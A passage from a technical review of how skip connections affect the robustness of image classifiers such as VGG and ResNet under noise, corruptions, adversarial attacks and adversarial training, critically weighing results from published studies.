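| ResNet-50 | Yes | 99.20% | 44.71% | 51.25% | 39.70% | 30.24% |
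| ResNet-50V2 | Yes | 99.30% | 48.91% | 55.91% | 56.34% | 36.31% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | Yes | 98.70% | 53.07% | 13.28% | 48.49% | 17.73% |

Cheng and Hu report a notable difference between residual and non-residual networks in their abstract without giving its direction, then write in their conclusion that non-residual networks appear to do better. The results support this for VGG-19, but the fully connected network did worse than ResNet-50 in two of the four tests. The residual networks also differed greatly from one another. ResNet-50V2, which moves normalisation and ReLU ahead of the convolutions in each branch, beat ResNet-50 by almost 17 points when edge pixels changed. Design choices other than residual connections therefore matter a lot here, and any of them could explain VGG-19's lead.

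VGG-19's lead also depends on the size of the perturbation. With ten pixels altered, ResNet-50V2 was slightly ahead of VGG-19 in three of the four tests, scoring 99.00% against 98.47% when any pixel could change. With 40 altered, VGG-19 led by four to six points in the white-pixel and edge-pixel tests, but by less than half a point in the other two. Changing 200 pixels completely from black to white produces a perturbation of length √200 ≈ 14. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 on all 784 pixels has a length of only about 2.8, so the largest differences come from perturbations that aren't small.

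The darkening test can also brighten pixels. Cheng and Hu count every pixel with a brightness b above 0 as white and change its brightness to (255 − b)/2. This turns a fully white pixel black but raises a faint grey pixel from 15 to 120. Some of the 200 alterations may therefore have brightened the blurred edge of a digit instead of erasing the digit.

The stopping rule gave the convolutional networks nearly equal clean accuracy, which makes their scores under noise easier to compare. But the networks took different numbers of passes through the data, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after each pass, so their training wasn't equal. A network that took four passes would have trained at a thousandth of the original rate in its last pass. Cheng and Hu don't report the number of passes. They also seem to have trained each network only once and averaged over repeated noise, so chance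 differences between training runs could account for part of the gap.

Greater depth is unlikely to explain why ResNet-50 did worse than VGG-19. When Cheng and Hu compared ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, deeper networks generally did as well or better. In three of the four tests, ResNet-34 lost accuracy in the first 50 alterations while ResNet-50 held up well. Cheng and Hu describe this as a depth threshold, but ResNet-50's residual branches also have three layers rather than ResNet-34's two, and that difference could be responsible.

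Cheng and Hu expect the threshold to disappear with more complex images. More generally, results from MNIST may not hold for photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, found that tests on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict how well networks handle corruption in larger images.

### Common corruptions in photographs

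ImageNet-C is a standard test of common corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. They score each network against AlexNet, an eight-layer plain network from 2012. The corruption error is the network's average error across the five levels, divided by AlexNet's. The relative corruption error compares how much each network's error increases:

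relative corruption error = (corrupted error − clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − AlexNet's clean error)

Both scores are percentages, and lower is better. They can rank networks differently, as the results for Gaussian noise show. This table lists each network's errors under noise, calculated from the published scores, and the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps.

| Network | Clean error | Error under noise | Corruption error | Rise in error | Relative corruption error | Share of accuracy kept |
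|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 100 | 45.1 points | 100 | 20% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 78.9% | 89 | 51.3 points | 114 | 29% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 72.7% | 82 | 46.9 points | 104 | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 70.9% | 80 | 47.0 points | 104 | 38% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes under noise than AlexNet, but noise raises its error by about two points more, so the relative score ranks it below AlexNet. However, ResNet-50 also had more accuracy to lose, and it keeps almost twice as large a share of its clean accuracy as AlexNet does.

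Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had a lower mean corruption error than VGG-19, at 76.7 against 88.9. Its relative score, which accounts for clean accuracy, was also lower, at 105.0 against 122.9. ResNet-18 likewise beat VGG-11 on both measures, at 84.7 against 93.5 and 103.9 against 123.3, although their clean errors were similar at 30.2% and 31.0%. AlexNet scored 100 on both measures, and Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that, after accounting for clean accuracy, robustness to corruption barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

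These results favour residual networks, but the standard VGG networks don't use batch normalisation and the ResNets do. Adding batch normalisation to VGG-19 lowered its mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6, which closed about 60% of the gap to ResNet-50. It also closed nearly all of the gap in the share of accuracy kept under Gaussian noise. Skip connections may contribute to the remaining gap, but ResNet-50's other features and its slightly higher clean accuracy may too.

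ImageNet-P, a companion test, uses much smaller perturbations and measures how often they change a network's answer. Gaussian noise changed ResNet-50's answer about 14% of the time, compared with 18% for VGG-19 and 16% for VGG-19 with batch normalisation. ResNet-50's advantage under noise didn't extend to every small, random change. VGG-19 changed its answer slightly less often than ResNet-50 when the picture shifted sideways one pixel at a time. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much a network's five most likely labels change, where lower scores mean more stable labels. Averaged over ten kinds of perturbation, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 were almost equal, at 78.6 and 78.3. VGG-11 was more stable than ResNet-18, at 83.9 against 87.0.

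### The smallest successful attack

The same architectures can rank in the opposite order under adversarial attack. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers, looking for the smallest perturbation that made each one give a randomly chosen wrong label. One attack, an iterated form of FGSM similar to PGD, limits the change to each colour value. Another, the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a perturbation of small length.

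AlexNet needed the largest perturbations, followed by the VGG networks and then ResNet-v2-152, a 152-layer residual network. Clean accuracy rose as the required perturbation fell. For the iterated attack, Su and colleagues fitted this formula, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

smallest change per colour value = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

For AlexNet's accuracy of 56.9%, the formula gives 0.038, or about 10 brightness steps out of 255. It gives about 7 steps for VGG-16 (71.5%), 5 for ResNet-v2-152 (77.8%), and only 3 for NASNet (82.7%), the most accurate network in the study.

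The formula makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness look more general than it is. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks, all on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network in the study beat them on both accuracy and robustness. A more accurate network on the frontier must be less robust, or it would beat the less accurate ones on both. Choosing these six networks therefore guarantees a trade-off, and the formula only describes its shape. Low accuracy alone doesn't make a network robust. One of the MobileNets, a small network for mobile devices, had an accuracy of 59.1%, close to AlexNet's, but was among the easiest to attack.

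VGG's advantage over ResNet doesn't come from being tested on easier images. Su and colleagues excluded images that a network already misclassified, and they found the same trend on 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. But the reason could be that the standard VGG networks lack batch normalisation, or some other difference between the architectures.

The results for perturbation length need more caution. The networks take images of different sizes, so Su and colleagues divided each length by the number of pixels, n. If the attacker changes every value by ε, the length is ε√n, and dividing by n gives ε/√n. A network that takes images 299 pixels wide would score 25% lower than one that takes images 224 pixels wide, even if both required the same change per value. Dividing by √n would avoid this. The results for the iterated attack don't have this problem, because they measure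 the change per colour value.

### Batch normalisation as a confound

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) tested pretrained ImageNet classifiers under Gaussian noise and PGD attacks. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five most likely labels.

| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean images | Gaussian noise | PGD |
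|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | No | 88.63% | 49.16% | 37.12% |
| VGG-11 | Yes | 89.81% | 49.95% | 26.12% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 88.65% | 79.62% | 31.07% |

ResNet-18 was about 30 points more accurate than either version of VGG-11 under noise, though all three networks had similar clean accuracy. Under PGD, it was six points less accurate than the standard VGG-11 but five points more accurate than the version with batch normalisation. Whether ResNet-18 appears more robust to PGD therefore depends on which VGG-11 it is compared with.

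In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with and without batch normalisation. Without it, the two networks had almost identical clean accuracy, so the comparison is unusually fair for standard architectures. The table gives accuracy under two attacks that limit the perturbation's length to 0.25.

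| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Clean images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | No | 71.59% | 15.55% | 16.66% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | No | 71.60% | 28.00% | 28.26% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | Yes | 73.37% | 6.04% | 6.82% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.54% | 19.50% | 20.19% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | No | 91.89% | 34.01% | 34.37% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | No | 92.15% | 29.24% | 17.09% |
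| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Yes | 93.7% | 28.61% | 24.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Yes | 95.6% | 9.15% | 8.72% |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 was about 12 points more robust than the VGG network when neither used batch normalisation, but on CIFAR-10 VGG-16 was more robust. If skip connections have a consistent effect, other differences between these architectures are large enough to hide it. One attack also isn't enough to measure the difference in robustness. On CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, VGG-16 was about five points ahead under PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack caused many more errors in ResNet-50 and increased the gap to 17 points.

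The way we limit the perturbation also matters. When Benz and colleagues instead let PGD change every colour value by up to 1/255, neither ImageNet network kept more than 2.2% accuracy without batch normalisation, so the 12-point difference almost vanished. The ImageNet inputs have 150,528 colour values, so such a change can have a length of √150,528 / 255 ≈ 1.5, six times the earlier limit. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the same change has a length of at most about 0.22. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept 63.18% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 49.33%.

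Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that help it classify clean images but that a small perturbation can easily reverse. They compared the loss gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. The two gradients pointed in less similar directions in networks with batch normalisation than in networks without it. Three other normalisation methods also reduced robustness in most of their tests. The gradients became less similar as ordinary training went on, which is another reason to want to know how many training passes Cheng and Hu used.

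Batch normalisation has a less consistent effect on accuracy under random noise. It helped VGG-19 on ImageNet-C, but Galloway and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy under every noise corruption they tested on CIFAR-10. They compared VGG-13 with a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, using special starting weights to train one version of the residual network without batch normalisation. Under Gaussian noise, the residual network was more accurate than VGG-13 only when both used batch normalisation. It scored 51.2% with batch normalisation, compared with 43.6% for VGG-13, and 63.3% without it, compared with 64.5%.

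In *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested VGG networks on 1,000 ImageNet images that every network in the study classified correctly. Batch normalisation raised the attacks' success rate by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for Carlini–Wagner. These results support the earlier findings that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable, but the effect is smaller than the drops that Galloway and colleagues measured.

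VGG and ResNet may also share their main weakness. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) retrained different parts of both kinds of network and traced the networks' vulnerability mainly to the early layers.

### More recent comparisons

AlexNet, VGG and the original ResNets are no longer leading image classifiers, so the older rankings are mainly useful for learning about the architectures. Juraev and colleagues also compared Inception V4 with Inception-ResNet V2, a related network with residual connections. Both had a top-5 accuracy of 95.3%. On average, the attacks succeeded 48.57% of the time against Inception V4 and 40.23% of the time against Inception-ResNet V2.

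The results of Su and colleagues point the same way, because they imply that Inception-ResNet-v2 was at least as robust as Inception-v4. Inception-v4 was not on their Pareto frontier, so some network on the frontier must have been at least as accurate and as robust. The only frontier networks that were accurate enough were Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet, and NASNet was the less robust of the two. Inception-ResNet-v2 and Inception-v4 are more closely related than VGG and ResNet, but they still aren't a matched pair. Juraev and colleagues list 164 layers for Inception-ResNet-v2 and 49 for Inception-v4, and Inception-ResNet-v2 has about 31% more parameters.

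John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, took three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on smaller datasets. The networks' ranking changed with the dataset. At the strongest random noise, ResNet-50 kept 40.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet-V2 kept 32.73%, but on MNIST ResNet-50 kept 7.31% and MobileNet-V2 kept 90.13%. The third network, DenseNet-121, has identical figures for random noise and FGSM on two of the four datasets, which suggests a copying error. All three architectures have skip connections of some kind, so the results can't show whether skip connections help.

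Even the ranking is doubtful. John and Behmanush used perturbation sizes from 0.001 to 0.5, and ResNet-50's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under random noise was 51.15%, compared with 92.44% on clean images. That best result presumably comes from the smallest perturbation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between adjacent brightness levels, far too little to explain a loss of 41 points. More likely, they prepared the clean and noisy images differently, for example by rescaling the colour values in only one of the tests.

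## Do skip connections make harmful perturbations easier to find?

FGSM and PGD search for harmful perturbations by following the gradient of the loss, and skip connections change that gradient by adding a path around each residual branch. If this makes the gradient more useful for finding these perturbations, an attack will find a larger share of them in a residual network than in a plain one, and the plain network will look more robust than it is.

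### Gradients that lose their structure with depth

Following a gradient works only if it still points roughly the right way after a small step. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this fails in networks with random starting weights. They computed the gradients of ReLU networks that take a single number as input, at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 plain layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered. The gradients of a 50-layer residual network kept much more structure.

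This happens because the gradient is a sum over all paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit along it is active. Suppose half the units in each layer are active for each of two inputs, and a quarter are active for both. Half the units active for one input are then also active for the other, so the correlation between the two gradients halves at every layer. After L layers it is 1/2ᴸ, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

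In a residual network, both gradients always include the skip connection. If the skip connection and the branch contribute equally to the gradient's variance, each block multiplies the correlation by (1 + ½) / (1 + 1) = ¾. The correlation still decays exponentially, to about 0.06 after ten blocks.

Slower decay also requires batch normalisation. The signal's variance grows from block to block, and normalisation inside each branch divides the signal by its spread, so the branch in block l contributes only about 1/l as much variance as the skip connection. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/√L with depth L. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 for a 100-layer residual network, or 0.7 if the network also multiplies each branch's output by 0.1, compared with practically zero for a plain network of that depth. They found the same contrast in convolutional networks of up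 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images.

These correlations are for pairs of different inputs, whereas an attack moves from an image to a slightly altered copy, which activates mostly the same units. If 99% of the units active for the image are also active for the copy in every layer, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.61 for 50 plain layers and 0.97 for 50 residual blocks with batch normalisation. This difference is smaller than the one for different inputs, but it still makes the residual network easier to attack.

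However, Balduzzi and colleagues analysed only untrained networks, expected shattering to decrease during training, and ran no attacks. Their results give reason to suspect that gradient attacks underestimate the vulnerability of deep plain networks, but don't show that this happens.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker even though harmful perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also use the term "shattered gradients", but for gradients that are missing or incorrect, for example because a defence includes a step with no derivative.

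They list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradient succeeds more often than one that uses it.
- An attack fails on some images even when the perturbation can be as large as it likes.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations where a gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.

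Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a network can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. A comparison of plain and residual networks should therefore apply several checks to both, such as giving PGD more steps until its success rate stops rising, running an attack that needs no gradient, and trying perturbations computed on other networks. If any of these removes a plain network's lead in robustness, the original attack was too weak. In the MNIST test of Zantedeschi and colleagues, perturbations transferred from other networks did less damage than those computed on the network itself, so this check showed no sign of masking.

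In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) report results that look like masking in a plain network, although they don't discuss them in those terms. They used PGD and DeepFool to attack networks trained on CIFAR-10. PGD ran for 40 steps and could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary is and moves the image towards it. The table shows averages over ten networks of each type, all trained with the Adam algorithm.

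| Network | Images fooled by PGD | Images fooled by DeepFool | DeepFool's largest change to a colour value, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 3,288 | 8,202 | 0.009 |
| VGG-11 with batch normalisation | 8,287 | 8,285 | 0.006 |
| ResNet-18 | 9,080 | 9,084 | 0.006 |

DeepFool fooled VGG-11 on about 4,900 more images than PGD. DeepFool's largest change to an image averaged 0.009, so at least about 70% of its perturbations must have been within PGD's limit. PGD therefore missed more than 2,000 images on which it could have fooled the network. It may have missed them because VGG-11 was so confident in its answers that the loss was almost flat around many images. DeepFool avoids this problem because it uses the differences between class scores instead of the loss.

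Testing with PGD alone would have made VGG-11 look far more robust than ResNet-18. The missing skip connections can't be the whole cause, because VGG-11 with batch normalisation also lacks them and shows no gap. The training algorithm mattered too. With stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, PGD fooled the standard VGG-11 on 7,039 images and DeepFool fooled it on 8,117.

This casts some doubt on the lead that VGG networks without batch normalisation had under PGD in earlier comparisons, but it doesn't explain all of that lead. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Benz and colleagues, VGG-16 without batch normalisation did as well under the Carlini–Wagner attack as under PGD.

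### Giving the skip connections more weight

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on one network and uses them to fool another whose parameters they can't see. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Skip Connections Matter* that perturbations computed on a residual network transfer better if the attacker gives the skip connections more weight in the gradient.

For three residual blocks, the gradient at the input is

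g · (1 + F₃′)(1 + F₂′)(1 + F₁′)

where g is the gradient at the output of the last block and each F′ is the Jacobian of a residual branch. Like a perturbation, the gradient takes every route through the blocks, and here there are eight. The skip gradient method multiplies every F′ by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the path through all three branches has an eighth of its original weight, while the path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. The source network still computes the same output for every image. Only the attacker's search changes.

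Wu and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all their source networks classified correctly and used ten-step PGD to change each colour value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for small images. The source networks were five ResNets and three DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its section. The table shows how often perturbations from five of these sources fooled Inception-V3, with γ = 0.5.

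| Source network | Ordinary PGD | Skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.80% | 36.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% |

With γ = 0.2, the success rate for ResNet-152 rose to 57.22%, more than double the rate for ordinary PGD. Against VGG-19 with batch normalisation, the same change raised the rate from 45.03% to 79.90%.

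Wu and colleagues conclude that more skip connections make perturbations more transferable. But under ordinary PGD, going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152 raised the success rate by only about three percentage points. The larger differences appear mainly when the attacker manipulates the gradient. All eight source networks also have skip connections, so the study can't compare them with a network that has none.

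The method can't provide that comparison either. In a plain network such as VGG, every path passes through every layer, so reducing the gradient at each layer shrinks every path's contribution equally. This doesn't change the gradient's sign, which is all that PGD uses. The method needs paths of different lengths, and skip connections are just one way to create them.

Wang, Mo and colleagues confirmed this in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) with Inception-V3, which has no skip connections but splits each block into parallel paths with different numbers of layers. They also tested ViT-B, a vision transformer with a skip connection around each attention and feed-forward module. The table gives success rates against two targets, with γ = 0.6. SENet-154 is a deep network with skip connections.

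| Source network | VGG-16, ordinary PGD | VGG-16, skip gradient method | SENet-154, ordinary PGD | SENet-154, skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.00% | 58.68% | 17.76% | 37.86% |
| ViT-B | 16.34% | 21.04% | 7.58% | 10.73% |
| Inception-V3 | 29.74% | 45.43% | 11.81% | 20.07% |

The transformer gained fewer points than Inception-V3 against both targets, even though only the transformer has skip connections. Against three adversarially trained targets, the success rate of perturbations from ResNet-50 rose only slightly, from 21.25% to 22.40% on one and by about two points or less on the others.

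It is uncertain why the short paths transfer better. Wu and colleagues believe that these paths carry low-level information that different networks share. Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer better when they move an image away from the distribution of natural data. For one residual block with a two-dimensional input, they prove that, under certain conditions, some γ below 1 aligns the gradient with that direction at least as well as γ = 1 does. This would count against the idea that skip connections protect against off-manifold perturbations if it also held in real networks, but a proof for one block in two dimensions is weak evidence that it does.

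### A good source is not necessarily an easy target

When Wu and colleagues attacked ResNet-152 directly, the skip gradient method succeeded on 99.87% of images and ordinary PGD on 99.91%, so the method doesn't show that residual networks are themselves easier to fool. A company also doesn't put its classifier at greater risk from this method by using skip connections, because the attacker chooses the source network. Even if the company deployed a plain network, an attacker could compute perturbations on a ResNet and use them against it.

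The method did strengthen direct one-step attacks, which shows that FGSM can miss harmful perturbations. At the same limit of 16/255, FGSM fooled ResNet-152 on 71.53% of images and DenseNet-201 on 81.51%. This made ResNet-152 look ten points more robust, but PGD fooled both networks on about 99.9%. FGSM also succeeded less often on deeper networks within each family, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a steeper loss that makes a single gradient less reliable. The same cause could explain why Cazenavette and colleagues found that narrow residual networks became more robust to FGSM with depth.

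### Transfer between VGG and ResNet

Ravikumar and colleagues found that perturbations transfer better from VGG to ResNet than from ResNet to VGG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to some extent on ImageNet. This is the opposite of what we might expect if skip connections made a network an especially good source. They conclude that attackers should use VGG networks as sources and defenders should avoid ResNets. Their finding doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, who compared two ways of attacking the same source, not a ResNet with a VGG.

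Ravikumar and colleagues measure transfer by taking the images that fooled the source and calculating the share that also fooled the target. This can favour a source on which PGD often fails. Suppose PGD fools one source on only the 400 most vulnerable of 1,000 images, and 300 of these also fool the target. The score is 75%. If PGD fools another source on all 1,000 images and 500 also fool the target, the score is only 50%, even though more images fooled the target. PGD failed on many images with the standard VGG-11, so this measure could inflate that network's score as a source.

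It is unlikely to explain the whole asymmetry. Su and colleagues counted every perturbation, including those that failed on the source, and still found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources among the 18 networks they attacked. They suggest this is because the other networks all build on VGG's simple convolutions. *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) compares networks that all use batch normalisation. Perturbations from VGG-16 fooled a 110-layer residual network 27.22% of the time, while the reverse attack succeeded 12.66% of the time.

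The evidence that ResNets are easier targets is weaker. A fair comparison of targets should use perturbations from a source that resembles neither. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PGD perturbations from Inception-V3 fooled VGG-16 29.74% of the time and ResNet-152 only 13.76%. For perturbations from ViT-B, the rates were 16.34% and 8.02%. Part of each gap may come from images that the targets misclassified even without perturbations, because VGG-16 is the less accurate target and Wang and colleagues only required the source networks to classify the original images correctly.

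*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) compared AlexNet, VGG and a small ResNet and reports the reverse of both conclusions. ResNet seemed to be the best source of perturbations, and VGG was the easiest target for perturbations from the other two. Details of the source network can matter as much as its family. In attacks on commercial image-recognition services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that VGG-16 was a better source than VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19, and that the effects of depth, pretraining and training data followed no common pattern. Finding that perturbations transfer better in one direction between one VGG and one ResNet is therefore poor evidence about skip connections.

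## Does the advantage survive adversarial training and the robustness benchmarks?

Most of the networks compared so far were trained only on clean images, and strong attacks defeat such networks with or without skip connections. An engineer who needs a robust classifier would use adversarial training, so it matters more whether skip connections still help after that. In the few direct comparisons, the best plain networks came within a few percentage points of residual networks in robust accuracy, and better training methods and more data add more than that. Skip connections may help mainly by making deep networks easier to train against attacks, which is unrelated to the data manifold.

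### VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained against attacks

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness*, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to minimise a weighted sum of two losses:

ξ · (loss on perturbed images) + (1 − ξ) · (loss on clean images)

Deng and colleagues trained each network with five values of ξ, which sets the balance between training on clean images and training against the attack. A network trains almost entirely on clean images when ξ is 0.001 and almost entirely against the attack when it is 0.999. They plotted each network's accuracy under attack against its accuracy on clean images. The best accuracy under attack was almost the same for VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

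After ordinary training, Benz and colleagues found VGG-16 much more robust than ResNet-50 to PGD attacks on the same dataset. Deng and colleagues allowed perturbations of a similar length (0.3), so adversarial training may have removed most of the difference. The two studies could also differ in other details of training and attack.

A perturbation of length 0.3, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 1.4 brightness steps out of 255. The usual limit of 8/255 allows perturbations almost six times as long, and the two networks might differ more at that size. Deng and colleagues report their results only as curves and don't name the attack algorithm, so we can't check how close the networks were or whether a stronger attack would reveal a difference between them.

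VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ in both type and size but did about equally well, so the result is not evidence for Deng and colleagues' claim that the type of network matters more for robustness than its size. When they varied only the depth and width of VGG, the larger networks were more accurate on both clean and perturbed images.

### Removing the skip connections from a Wide-ResNet

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to find out which design choices matter. They focused on residual networks because they considered it "well-founded" that skip connections improve robustness, but they included one plain design that uses the two-convolution basic block of a Wide-ResNet without the skip connection.

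They trained it on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises wrong answers on clean images and any change in the output when an attack perturbs the image. They then attacked it with PGD and with a 40-step attack that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, both limited to perturbations of 8/255. The residual networks in the comparison ranged from WRN-28-10 (28 layers, 36.5 million parameters) to WRN-70-16 (70 layers, 267 million parameters). The last number in each name is the widening factor, which multiplies the number of channels in every layer.

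Huang and colleagues provide the closest thing to a matched comparison of plain and residual networks under adversarial training, but they only plot the plain network's results and don't discuss them. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, the plot's axis runs from 50% to 55%, while the axis of a similar plot without the plain network starts at 52.5%. This suggests that the weakest plain network scored about 50%, a few points below the residual networks.

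Another plot from Huang and colleagues compares two positions for the activation function in plain networks only. Normalisation and ReLU come after each convolution in a post-activation design and before it in a pre-activation design. The plot's axis reaches down to 37.5%. Since the pre-activation version stayed at about 50% or above in the other plots, the lowest scores they found probably belong to post-activation networks.

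A difference of more than ten points between these two plain versions would be strange. Without skip connections, both repeat convolution, normalisation and ReLU in the same cycle, so they can differ only at the beginning and end of the network. In a residual network, the placement of these operations matters more because it determines what the skip connection bypasses. If the plain versions did differ that much, the most likely reason is that training was unstable and some deep plain networks trained badly. The skip connection would then appear to help by a few points when the plain network trains well and by much more when it doesn't.

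Huang and colleagues also tested a skip connection inside the residual branch. A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module computes a factor s between 0 and 1 for each channel and multiplies the channel by it. Adding a skip connection around the module changes the factor from s to 1 + s, which lies between 1 and 2. The module can no longer scale a channel down to near zero, and it can change the relative strength of two channels by at most a factor of 2. The table gives the results for a large network on CIFAR-10.

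| Version | Clean accuracy | Carlini–Wagner attack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SE module | 85.47% | 55.07% | 64.4% |
| SE module | 84.56% | 54.52% | 64.5% |
| SE module with its own skip connection | 85.75% | 55.95% | 65.2% |

The skip connection raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. The network kept about the same share of its accuracy under attack, so most of the benefit came from classifying more clean images correctly. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary module suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. That explanation is consistent with these results and doesn't involve the data manifold.

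### How much the rest of the design matters

Every other network in the study had skip connections, so the remaining results compare different kinds of residual network. Huang and colleagues started from the basic block of WRN-70-16 and improved it in steps. The bottleneck block uses three convolutions instead of two, and only the middle one combines neighbouring positions in the image. Aggregated convolution splits that middle convolution into several parallel ones. Hierarchical convolution also passes the output of one group of channels to the next. The last step adds the SE module with its own skip connection.

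| Block | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 54.52% | 27.24% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 55.07% | 28.61% |
| … with aggregated convolution | 85.47% | 55.53% | 28.80% |
| … and hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 56.94% | 29.65% |
| … and the SE module | 86.55% | 57.78% | 29.91% |

All five networks had between 262 and 270 million parameters and needed about the same computation. On CIFAR-10, the design changes together added 3.3 points of robust accuracy, 1.4 of them from hierarchical convolution. Robust accuracy increased about three times as much as clean accuracy, so design can affect robustness itself as well as overall accuracy.

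A Wide-ResNet has three stages, normally with the same number of blocks and the same widening factor in each. Huang and colleagues also varied these proportions, training 343 networks with different numbers of blocks per stage and 512 with different widening factors. Moving blocks or channels between stages made networks more robust, but adding more did not reliably do so. The best networks had fewer blocks and a smaller widening factor in the last stage.

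For a fixed amount of computation, robustness was highest when the number of blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and widening factors. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so blocks make up 29% of the sum. The redesigned network with about the same computation has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15. Increasing the share of blocks beyond 70% quickly reduced robustness.

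Huang and colleagues combined the improved block with the new proportions in a family of networks they call RobustResNet. The table compares the smallest and largest of these with Wide-ResNets that need about the same amount of computation, all trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% | 61.0% |
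| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% | 63.7% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51% | 52.80% | 61.7% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 87.10% | 56.29% | 64.6% |

These gains of 2.8 and 3.5 points are probably about as large as the effect of removing the skip connections when the resulting plain network still trains well. Comparing a plain and a residual network that also differ in block design or proportions could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about skip connections.

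The size of the gain also depends on the training method. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 5.1 points after standard adversarial training, by 2.6 after TRADES, and by 1.5 after MART, a method that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies. Similarly, a difference between plain and residual networks found under one of these methods might not hold under another.

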